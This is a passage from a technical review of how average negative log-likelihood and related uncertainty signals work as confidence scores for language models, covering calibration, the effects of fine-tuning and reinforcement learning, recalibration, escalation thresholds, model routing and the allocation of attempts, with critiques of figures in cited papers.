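The calibration error halved between the smallest and largest models, but mean confidence rose only from about 0.82 to 0.86. The larger models gave much the same scores but were right more often. Converted to average NLL, the typical score was about 0.20 in the smallest model, which had a 73% error rate, and about 0.15 in the largest, which had a 41% error rate.

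*The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) used four other uncertainty measures, including semantic entropy, and found that larger models tend to get lower values on TriviaQA, GSM8K and a set of programming problems. A threshold chosen on a small model would then flag fewer of a larger model's answers than the developer intended.

Compressing a model has a much smaller effect. For five tuned Qwen3 models, storing the weights as 8-bit numbers changed AUROC and calibration error by at most 0.004. A more aggressive method, AWQ, lowered the 14B model's AUROC from 0.700 to 0.695 and raised its calibration error from 0.292 to 0.319.

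### What human feedback changes

The early evidence came from multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single token. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues found that large models' probabilities for the options were well calibrated. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that the base model was well calibrated but became clearly less so after further training, which included human feedback. Most of the chat models Plaut and colleagues tested in 2024 were overconfident too.

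One explanation is the training objective. Base models learn by minimising the NLL of existing text, which pushes their probabilities towards the true frequencies. Suppose a model cannot tell certain questions apart, and the right answer is X for 60% of them and Y for the rest. Giving X a probability of 0.7 leads to an expected NLL of 0.696 on the right answers. A probability of 0.6 gives the minimum, 0.673.

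Training a model by rewarding right answers pushes its probabilities away from how often each answer is right. Suppose X is the right answer to 60% of a group of similar questions, and Y is the right answer to the other 40%. A model that samples X with probability 0.6 and Y otherwise is right 52% of the time. This rises to 54% if it samples X with probability 0.7, and to 60% if it always answers X. The reward is therefore highest when the model gives X a probability of one. The NLL of its answers is then zero on every question in the group, including the 40% it gets wrong.

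In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) developed the first half of this argument into a theory of when base models should be calibrated. They tested it in more than 650 experiments, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and four sets of mathematics and trivia questions. For each question, they sampled 50 answers, grouped them by meaning and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. This measure differs from average NLL, which also reflects wording.

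Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters, and calibration did not depend on accuracy. Many tuned models were overconfident. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, may be part of the cause. The base version of Mistral-7B and a version trained on example responses were both better calibrated than a version trained further with this method.

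Step-by-step reasoning also made calibration worse. Base models that reasoned before answering mathematics questions were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up well under 100% of the samples. Nakkiran and colleagues had predicted a calibration problem here because their theory requires that the model can estimate its distribution of answers before it starts writing.

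Tao and colleagues' tables show that further training made token probabilities a worse estimate of the chance of being right but, on the questions they tested, generally a better way to rank answers. Calibration error was higher in the tuned model at all six sizes with a base version, rising from 0.324 to 0.418 at 4 billion parameters, for example. AUROC was higher at five of the six. Their text appears to contradict the findings above because it reports that further training improved both calibration and ranking for every type of score, but the tables don't support the calibration claim for token probabilities. The Llama results on full sentences show that tuning can also make ranking worse.

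The type of tuning may matter too. Nguyen suggests that it explains why average log-probability worked better for Qwen than for Llama, but notes that three model families are too few to establish the cause.

### What reinforcement learning for reasoning changes

Developers often train reasoning models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more probable. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) describes rapid entropy collapse early in this training as a recurring problem. As the token distributions sharpen, the average NLL of the model's own output falls.

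That fall alone does not mean the model has improved. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that average token entropy can drop because training has removed errors, redundant wording or useful alternative solutions. The average combines tokens from successful and failed attempts, and from reasoning and formatting.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, measured the effect on Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode switched off. (This is a different Ma from the one in earlier sections.) During training, mean confidence on the AIME 2024 competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. The results before and after training were:

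| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.7% | 90.4% | 0.743 | 0.726 |
| AIME 2024 | 27.5% | 42.5% | 0.750 | 0.736 |
| AIME 2025 | 20.0% | 29.2% | 0.796 | 0.742 |
| AMC 2023 | 63.2% | 76.1% | 0.832 | 0.850 |
| AMC 2024 | 49.4% | 63.9% | 0.759 | 0.693 |

The mean AUROC fell from 0.776 to 0.749. (The paper prints 0.796 instead of 0.776, which does not match its five results.) The drop is small given how much confidence rose, and the individual changes are noisy because the competitions have few problems. The AUROC rose on three sets of programming problems, from 0.634 to 0.693 on one of them, but the table does not label the type of confidence used.

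The paper defines confidence as the product of all token probabilities, but these values don't seem to fit that definition. For a solution of 1,000 tokens, a product of 0.88 would require an average NLL of 0.00013. The figures look more like a geometric mean, or a product over the final answer alone. If they are geometric means, the typical average NLL fell from about 0.13 to 0.02 during training. A threshold of 0.10 would then have flagged most answers before training and very few afterwards, even though more than half of the AIME answers were still wrong.

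Under this objective, any division of the probability among correct responses earns the same reward. The model can collapse onto one of them but doesn't have to, so Ma, Wen and colleagues overstate the mathematics when they argue that the best solution puts all the probability on a single correct response. Certainty does increase the reward when the model cannot determine which answer is right, as in the 60/40 example.

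A model trained to reason can still have a useful score. Tao and colleagues ran the same Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, and the AUROC was higher with it on at every size. Because this AUROC pools different questions, easy questions or the length of the reasoning could account for some of the gain.

Changing the training objective can preserve the ranking of answers by confidence. In the comparison by Ma, Wen and colleagues, a method called CCGSPG, which takes token-based confidence into account during reinforcement learning, had a mean AUROC of 0.815. Its accuracy was 57.6%, compared with 60.4% for ordinary training. Their own method has the model state its confidence after the answer and rewards that statement separately. It maintained accuracy, at 60.8%, and lowered the calibration error to 0.128, but it calibrates the stated confidence, not the token probabilities.

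### Different tokenisers

Two models can assign the same probability to the same text and still have different average NLLs, because their tokenisers divide it into different numbers of tokens. Suppose both give an answer a total NLL of 6, but the first model splits it into 10 tokens and the second into 15. Their averages are then 0.6 and 0.4, so the second model looks more confident even though both assign the answer the same probability. Models in one family usually share a tokeniser, so the problem mainly affects comparisons between families.

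Dividing the total by the number of characters removes this difference. If the answer has 40 characters, both models score 0.15 per character. Researchers often divide by bytes instead and use base-2 logarithms, which gives bits per byte. Either unit works if it is the same for every model, but dividing by bytes gives lower scores to text in languages such as Hindi or Chinese, where one character takes several bytes. The end marker adds to the total but has no characters, so the total should include it for all models or for none.

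Averaging NLL per character instead of per token can change how a single model's answers rank. Suppose one answer has a total NLL of 0.6 over two tokens and 12 characters, and another has 0.4 over two tokens and four characters. The first has the higher NLL per token (0.30 against 0.20), but the second has the higher NLL per character (0.10 against 0.05). Such reversals are likely in practice because numbers and rare names often take more tokens per character than common words. A per-character score therefore needs to be tested separately for how well it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

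Changing the unit also doesn't remove the larger differences between models. A model sharpened by reinforcement learning will have low values in any unit, and two models rarely write the same answer in the same words.

### Recalibrating each model

The more general solution is to convert each model's scores into estimated risks of error, using graded answers from that model. A common choice is logistic regression, which fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$:

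$$\text{estimated risk} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+b\,s)}},$$

where $s$ is the average NLL. Suppose the fit gives $a=-2$ and $b=5$ for one model, and $a=-1$ and $b=10$ for another. An average NLL of 0.2 then means a 27% risk for the first model and a 73% risk for the second. The risk reaches 50% at an NLL of 0.4 for the first and 0.1 for the second.

This matters most when a system chooses between answers from different models. If the first model's answer has an NLL of 0.3 and the second's has 0.2, the second has the better raw score, but the first has the lower estimated risk (38% versus 73%).

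When $b$ is positive, the conversion leaves each model's AUROC unchanged. If $b$ is close to zero, the score carries little information for that model. A negative $b$ means that wrong answers tend to have lower NLLs, as they did on the mathematics templates in *LPDS*. The fit applies only to the conditions under which it was made, so it needs a new check on graded answers when the model version, prompt, decoding setting or mix of questions changes.

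More flexible methods can worsen the ranking. Ma, Wen and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict correctness from token statistics after reinforcement learning. It reduced overconfidence, but the mean AUROC fell from 0.749 to 0.575. A two-parameter fit is much less able to distort the ranking.

Without labels, a developer can still convert each score to a percentile among the same model's scores on ordinary questions. Flagging everything above the 90th percentile then selects about 10% of answers from any model. But if one model is wrong 5% of the time and another 50%, an answer from the second will usually be much more likely to be wrong than one at the same percentile from the first.

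### Ranking models by their own confidence

Average log-probability can also serve as a label for choosing between models, one that needs no human annotation. Poerwawinata and Qiao tried this in *Discovering Expert LLMs via Next-Token Log Probabilities and Supervised Ranking*, a University of Amsterdam entry to the 2025 round of TREC, a series of shared tests for search systems. The task was to rank a large pool of language models by how well each would answer a new query, without running them.

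The organisers supplied the models' ungraded responses to 14,940 earlier queries. Poerwawinata and Qiao labelled each response by its mean log-probability: 2 if above −1, 1 if between −2 and −1, and 0 if lower. They then trained a ranking program to predict these labels from the text of the query, the model's identifier, and the mean and spread of the model's highest 1% of scores.

The evaluation measure, NDCG@10, looks at the first ten models in each ranking and gives more credit for placing good ones near the top, with 1 as a perfect score. The results were:

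| Method | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| Similarity between the query and each model's topic tags | 0.013 |
| Similarity between the query and each model's response | 0.195 |
| Trained ranker, without the query text | 0.359 |
| Trained ranker, all inputs | 0.364 |
| Trained ranker, without the summary of each model's scores | 0.370 |

The trained rankers did much better than the two similarity methods, but the similarity methods were not trained for the task, so the gap does not show how much of the gain came from log-probability labels. Removing the query text lowered performance by only 0.005, so the ranker had mostly learned a fixed order of models, which it applied to both biology and law. A developer could also get such an order by grading a sample of each model's answers, and that order would reflect accuracy directly.

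A later version added statistics for each of 100 topics and reached 0.405. That figure comes from 342 development queries, so it is not directly comparable with the figures in the table. The paper gives no margins of error.

Raw scores were also unusually easy to compare in this pool because all the models shared one base model and differed only in the documents they could retrieve. Differences in tokeniser or training therefore could not distort the comparison. In a mixed pool, the fixed cut-offs at −1 and −2 could give the top label to almost everything written by a model whose tuning had made it very confident. Poerwawinata and Qiao acknowledge that their labels may favour overconfident models over capable ones, and cite a proof by Veličković and colleagues that a model can be confident and wrong.

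## Setting a threshold and acting on it

A developer using average NLL has to decide what the system should do with a doubtful answer and how high the score must be to trigger that action. Both choices depend on how much harm errors do, what resources the remedies take, and graded answers from the system's own workload.

### The procedure

1. List the actions available. The system can show the answer anyway, decline to answer, try again, or escalate the question to a stronger model.
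2. Collect a few hundred graded answers from the real workload, as for measuring AUROC. If escalation is an option, grade the stronger model's answers to the same questions too.
3. Sort the questions by average NLL, divide them into groups of equal size and plot each group's error rate against its score.
4. Put a cost on an error, an escalation and a refusal. Compute the cost of each action in each group, and place a threshold wherever the cheapest action changes.
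5. Check the thresholds on graded questions that played no part in choosing them.
6. Repeat the exercise when the model, the prompt, the decoding settings or the type of question changes.

Declining to answer helps if the model's answer is wrong. Escalating to a stronger model helps only if the small model is wrong and the stronger one is right. Trying again helps if another attempt would succeed and the system can identify which attempt to keep. Average NLL is often a poor way to choose between attempts.

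Here is an invented workload of 500 questions in five groups of 100. An error costs $1 and an escalation costs $0.20. A refusal costs $0.40 because a staff member then answers the question correctly.

| Average NLL | Errors, small model | Errors, large model | Cost of answering | Cost of escalating | Cost of declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 8 | 5 | $8 | $25 | $40 |
| 0.05–0.10 | 14 | 7 | $14 | $27 | $40 |
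| 0.10–0.20 | 25 | 10 | $25 | $30 | $40 |
| 0.20–0.40 | 41 | 15 | $41 | $35 | $40 |
| Above 0.40 | 62 | 47 | $62 | $67 | $40 |

The cheapest policy is to use the small model's answer when its average negative log-likelihood is below 0.20, escalate to the large model between 0.20 and 0.40, and decline to answer above 0.40. This costs $122, compared with $150 for always using the small model's answer and $184 for always escalating. The small model makes the most errors in the group above 0.40, but escalating those questions wastes money because the large model also misses many of them, which a plot of the small model's error rate alone would not show.

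If the only options are answering and declining, declining is better when the risk of error exceeds the cost of a refusal divided by the cost of an error, which is 40% here. If the only options are answering and escalating, escalating is better when it lowers the error rate by more than the cost of an escalation divided by the cost of an error, which is 20 percentage points here.

Groups of 100 questions give only a rough threshold. The large model's count of 15 errors in the fourth group is uncertain by about 7 either way, so these data can't show whether escalating ($35) is really cheaper than declining ($40). Grading more questions with scores near the threshold would help most.

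After launch, operators can track the share of questions above each threshold without grading any answers, and a sudden change in that share suggests that the model or the questions have changed. But the error rate can rise while the share stays the same, so someone has to keep grading a small random sample of answers, including ones the system accepted.

### What escalation gained on MMLU-Pro

Nguyen measured the effect of escalation on MMLU-Pro. Three small models answered the questions, and the questions whose answers had the lowest average log-probability went to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table gives the mean accuracy over the three models. The last two columns are not in the paper. They give the accuracy expected from escalating the same share of questions at random and from a perfect rule, which first escalates the questions that only the stronger model gets right.

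| Share escalated | Accuracy using the score | Random escalation | Perfect rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35.8% | 35.8% | 35.8% |
| 20% | 45.3% | 44.4% | 55.8% |
| 40% | 55.8% | 53.0% | 75.8% |
| 60% | 65.1% | 61.5% | 78.7% or more |
| 80% | 74.1% | 70.1% | 78.7% or more |
| 100% | 78.7% | 78.7% | 78.7% |

Escalating a random 20% of the questions closes a fifth of the 42.9-point gap between the models, adding 8.6 points. Choosing the questions by score added 9.5 points. The advantage over random escalation was 0.9 points at 20%, 2.8 at 40%, 3.6 at 60% and 4.0 at 80%. Nguyen reports that escalating 80% of the questions by score preserves 94% of the stronger model's accuracy, but random escalation would preserve 89%.

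The advantage at 20% escalation may be smaller still. The small models' separate accuracies (43.7%, 36.2% and 30.5%) average 36.8%, but the escalation table starts at 35.8%. If 36.8% is the right starting point and the other rows are correct, random escalation would reach 45.2%, and using the score would add only 0.1 percentage points.

The gains were small partly because the score had only a moderate AUROC on these questions, and partly because the small models were weak. They got 64% of the questions wrong, so even a perfect error detector could find errors only about 1.6 times as often as random choice. If they had been wrong 10% of the time, it could have found errors ten times as often.

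Questions that are hard for both models also limit the gain. Escalation fixed a net 48, 53, 47, 45 and 23 errors per 100 questions in the five fifths, ordered from least to most confident. The second fifth gained more than the first, probably because the first contained more questions that the stronger model also missed. For example, the weaker and stronger models might get 15% and 63% right in the first fifth, and 22% and 75% in the second.

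The score's main use here was therefore to identify the most confident fifth, where escalation gained about half as much as elsewhere. This also means that the best policy depends very little on the exact threshold:

| Cost of an escalation, as a share of the cost of an error | Cheapest share to escalate |
|---|---|
| Below 23% | All |
| 23% to 45% | 80% |
| 45% to 50% | 40% or 60% |
| Above 50% | None |

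Without a score, the best policy is to escalate either every question or none. Using the score improves on the better of those two policies by the equivalent of at most four errors per 100 questions, when an escalation counts as about 43% of an error. If an escalation counts as 30% of an error, the improvement is 1.4 errors per 100 questions. These figures leave out the time users spend waiting for small-model answers that the system then discards.

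Nguyen expects larger savings on tasks like TriviaQA, where the small models got 55% to 72% of the questions right. This is plausible because random escalation would waste more calls there and the score's AUROC was higher.

### Switching models within one solution

A long solution may need the stronger model for only a few of its steps. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Efficient Reasoning*, present a method called STEER that switches between a small and a large model as a solution progresses:

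1. The small model writes the first step of every solution.
2. STEER takes the largest logit at each token and averages these values over the step. For mathematics it uses only the tokens in mathematical expressions.
3. It fits two bell curves to the scores of all the solutions in progress, one for confident steps and one for doubtful steps. It then computes the probability that each step belongs to the confident curve.
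4. If that probability is below a threshold, the large model rewrites the first step.
5. After that, the score of each step determines which model writes the next one. Later steps stay in the solution even if they are doubtful.

The largest-logit score is related to average NLL but can behave differently, because adding 5 to every logit raises the score by 5 and leaves every probability unchanged. Lee and colleagues compared the largest logit with entropy and with the highest token probability on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. All three worked about equally well when only the least confident solutions went to the large model, and the largest logit did better than the other two as more solutions went to it.

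The table shows mean accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks and over three others, which cover planning, questions that require combining facts, and rule-based puzzles. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, gives the accuracy expected from sending whole questions to the large model at random, using as much computation as STEER did.

| Models and tasks | Small model | Large model | STEER | Computation saved by STEER | Random routing |
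|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B and 12B, mathematics | 36.2% | 44.9% | 44.9% | 18% | 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B and 7B, mathematics | 35.3% | 38.7% | 39.3% | 38% | 37.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B and 12B, other tasks | 47.8% | 63.4% | 58.0% | 31% | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, other tasks | 27.9% | 54.0% | 45.5% | 30% | 44.3% |

STEER matched or slightly beat the large model on mathematics but fell 5 to 9 points short of it on the other tasks. Its advantage over random routing was 1.2 to 2.5 points, about the same as the gain from escalating whole questions based on average log-probability.

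The abstract reports that STEER was 20% more accurate than the large model on the AIME competition, with 48% less computation. The 20% is a relative gain, since STEER solved 12 of the 120 problems (10.0%) and the large model solved 10 (8.3%). With the Gemma models, STEER solved two fewer AIME problems than the large model. Lee and colleagues also chose each method's threshold by trying several values and keeping the best, so a threshold fixed in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

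STEER has practical drawbacks too. After each switch between models, the new model has to process all the text generated so far. The developer needs the logits of both models, which commercial services don't return. Fitting the curves also requires a batch of solutions in progress, and splitting MATH500 into ten separate batches lowered accuracy from 85.8% to 83.9%. The large model generated a greater share of the steps in solutions that turned out wrong, so some of the extra computation went to problems that neither model could solve.

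### Paying for a better signal

If average NLL is too weak for the decision, a developer can use more compute to gather more evidence. Zhu, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, rank uncertainty methods by how much text the model has to write. Sampling ten answers takes ten times as much generation as sampling one. Scoring only the first quarter of an answer takes about a quarter as much, and using a separate small model that reads only the prompt takes none. They found that part of an answer was often enough to estimate uncertainty.

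Their score for partial answers also uses the size of the logits, but it treats large logits as a sign of uncertainty, whereas STEER treats them as a sign of confidence. Both can be right, because the two methods combine the logits differently and were tested on different tasks. Before using either one, a developer should check on graded answers whether higher scores go with correct or incorrect answers.

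The main alternatives compare as follows. The figures for two samples come from *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026). Those for probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's hidden states, come from *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026).

| Signal | Extra cost | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|
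| Self-assessment before answering | One token, 0.5 to 0.8 seconds | 0.56–0.64 on MMLU-Pro, against 0.65–0.71 for average NLL |
| Whether two final answers agree | One more answer | 0.76–0.78 on reasoning tasks, against 0.53–0.68 for average NLL |
| Semantic entropy | Usually 5 to 10 answers, plus a model to group them | Higher than average NLL in some tests, lower in others |
| Probe on hidden states | Thousands of graded answers, and open weights | 0.64–0.85 on mathematics, with no comparison to average NLL |

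Self-assessment was less accurate on TriviaQA too, with a mean AUROC of 0.703 against 0.782 for average log-probability. Nguyen tried to improve it by adding related reference material to the prompt. On Qwen, adding only close matches raised the AUROC from 0.562 to 0.599, but including looser matches lowered it to 0.511. Nguyen suggests that the looser matches confused the model.

Comparing two final answers gives the clearest improvement for one extra generation. Nguyen and colleagues (not the Nguyen of the escalation test) extracted the final answer from each of two solutions and checked whether they matched. This had an AUROC of 0.76–0.78, much higher than word overlap between whole replies had in the escalation test. One likely reason is that two solutions can reach the same result in different words. The figure is slightly inflated, because it measures how well agreement predicts whether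 the vote of those two samples is correct, and when two answers differ, at least one of them must be wrong.

### Probes for choosing a model

A probe can estimate the chance of success before the model writes anything. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden state at the end of the prompt, using graded solutions as labels. For each of 6,000 training problems from the MATH dataset, they generated five solutions at each reasoning setting of GPT-OSS-20B and 50 with each of the smaller Qwen models. That comes to 30,000 solutions per GPT-OSS-20B setting and 300,000 per Qwen model.

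Their router then picks the model with the highest value of

$$\hat{p}_i(x) - \lambda\,\hat{c}_i ,$$

where $\hat{p}_i(x)$ is the probe's estimate that model $i$ will answer question $x$ correctly, $\hat{c}_i$ is that model's typical cost on a scale from zero to one, and $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. Suppose a cheap model has a 0.70 chance of success and a cost of 0.1, while an expensive one has a 0.90 chance and a cost of 1. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the values are 0.69 and 0.80, so the router picks the expensive model. With $\lambda = 0.3$, they are 0.67 and 0.60, and it picks the cheap one. The rule compares success probabilities, so it avoids spending money on a question that every model will probably miss.

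The pool contained two seven-billion-parameter models and GPT-OSS-20B at three reasoning levels, and every system took a majority vote over five answers. On MATH, the router matched the best single model's 92% accuracy at about 70% lower cost. On AIME 2025, it matched the best model's 93.3%. The paper reports a 37% saving, although its dollar figures ($1.15 instead of $1.75) give 34%. On GSM8K, a seven-billion-parameter model alone reached 94.5% for $0.34, while GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning reached 94.4% for $2.40. A developer could have found that saving without a router by testing each model once.

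These savings come from the best points on a curve that the researchers traced by varying $\lambda$. A developer has to choose $\lambda$ before seeing the results, so the savings in practice may be smaller. AIME 2025 also has only 30 problems.

Probes became less reliable as GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer. Their AUROC fell from 0.78 at low reasoning to 0.70 at medium and 0.64 at high, while the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. At high reasoning, a small neural network raised the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.76.

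### Combining signals

Adding more signals can make the result worse. Nguyen averaged four signals with equal weights: average log-probability, self-assessment, the word overlap between two answers, and the question's similarity to entries in a reference collection. Compared with log-probability alone, this lowered the AUROC from 0.714 to 0.523 on Qwen, from 0.650 to 0.643 on Llama, and from 0.678 to 0.643 on Mistral.

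The similarity signal was harmful. Its AUROC was 0.41 to 0.43, worse than chance, because harder subjects such as law happened to have closer matches in the collection. A simple average also gives the most influence to the signal that varies most. If one signal runs from 0.90 to 0.95 and another from 0 to 1, the second almost entirely determines the order of the averages.

Logistic regression on graded answers avoids both problems because it can give a useless signal a weight near zero and a reversed signal a negative weight. But it needs enough examples to give stable results. When Nguyen trained the question classifier on 25 labelled questions, the AUROC ranged from 0.484 to 0.757 across the three models, and it became reasonably stable only with 250 to 500 questions. That classifier had over a thousand inputs, so a regression on four signals should need fewer examples.

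### Dividing a budget of attempts

A system with only one model can still decide how many attempts each question gets. *DIPA* (2026) estimates difficulty from signals that need no training, then gives difficult questions a larger share of a fixed budget. It reports better results than both an even split and trained allocation methods on mathematics, coding and question answering.

Giving the most attempts to the hardest questions works only if the budget is large enough to solve them. If a model solves a question with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance that attempt $k+1$ is the first to succeed is

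$$p(1-p)^k .$$

If each attempt at a question succeeds independently with probability $p$, a fourth attempt raises the chance of at least one success by 0.105 when $p = 0.25$. The increase is only 0.001 when $p = 0.9$, because at least one of the first three attempts has almost certainly succeeded, and 0.010 when $p = 0.01$, because the fourth will probably fail too. After $k$ attempts, the increase from one more is largest at $p = 1/(k+1)$, so a small budget of attempts is best used on questions of intermediate difficulty.

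In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae (2026) measured how much this matters by replaying stored attempts at mathematics and programming problems, with an average of 16 attempts per problem. The best published rule that favours hard questions achieved at least half of the possible improvement over an even split on workloads where at least a quarter of the model's attempts succeeded. Where less than a tenth succeeded, the same rule achieved at most 13%, even though Bae gave it the true success rates.

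A more informative difficulty signal helped much more than a better allocation rule. When a checker could confirm correct answers, allocating attempts by a related model's past results on the same problems raised the share solved on the hardest workload from 14% to 27%. Signals that take little compute, including an NLL computed by a small Qwen model, gave no gain on that workload. The gain from the allocation method Bae recommends disappeared when the signal's rank correlation with the true success rates fell below about 0.3 to 0.4. A developer can measure that correlation on a graded sample before changing how the system allocates attempts.

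Nguyen, Gupta and Le tested average NLL directly in this role, without a checker. Each question first received one sample, or two when the signal was agreement. The system then distributed the remaining attempts by estimated success probability, up to an average of four per question, and took a majority vote. Mean accuracy over five reasoning benchmarks was:

| Signal | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
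|---|---|---|---|
| None (even split) | 45.0% | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| Average NLL | 44.9% | 45.9% | 60.8% |
| Total NLL | 44.4% | 45.5% | 60.8% |
| Agreement between two samples | 47.0% | 47.9% | 62.9% |

Average NLL gained at most one point over an even split, while agreement gained two to three. Total NLL did no better than average NLL, although its AUROC for detecting wrong answers was much higher (0.74 to 0.76). A signal can therefore be good at finding errors but poor at finding the questions where more attempts would help. The conversion to probabilities may also have hurt total NLL. It rescales scores using the highest and lowest in the dataset, so one extremely long answer can compress all the other scores into a narrow range.

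Extra attempts can reduce accuracy when the system chooses an answer by majority vote. If a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 40% of the time, a majority vote over three attempts is right only 35% of the time. If the model is right 60% of the time, the same vote raises accuracy to 65%. On MATH500, the agreement method gave the most attempts to the hardest problems, but its accuracy gain was largest on easier ones for all three models. With an average of 16 attempts per question, it no longer had a clear advantage over giving every question the same number of attempts.

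A system can also update its difficulty estimates after each attempt. Zuo and Zhu (2025), in *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute*, treat each attempt as evidence about the question's difficulty and shift compute away from questions that look unsolvable. They report gains of up to 11.1 percentage points on MATH-500 and 11.2 on LiveCodeBench over splitting compute evenly.
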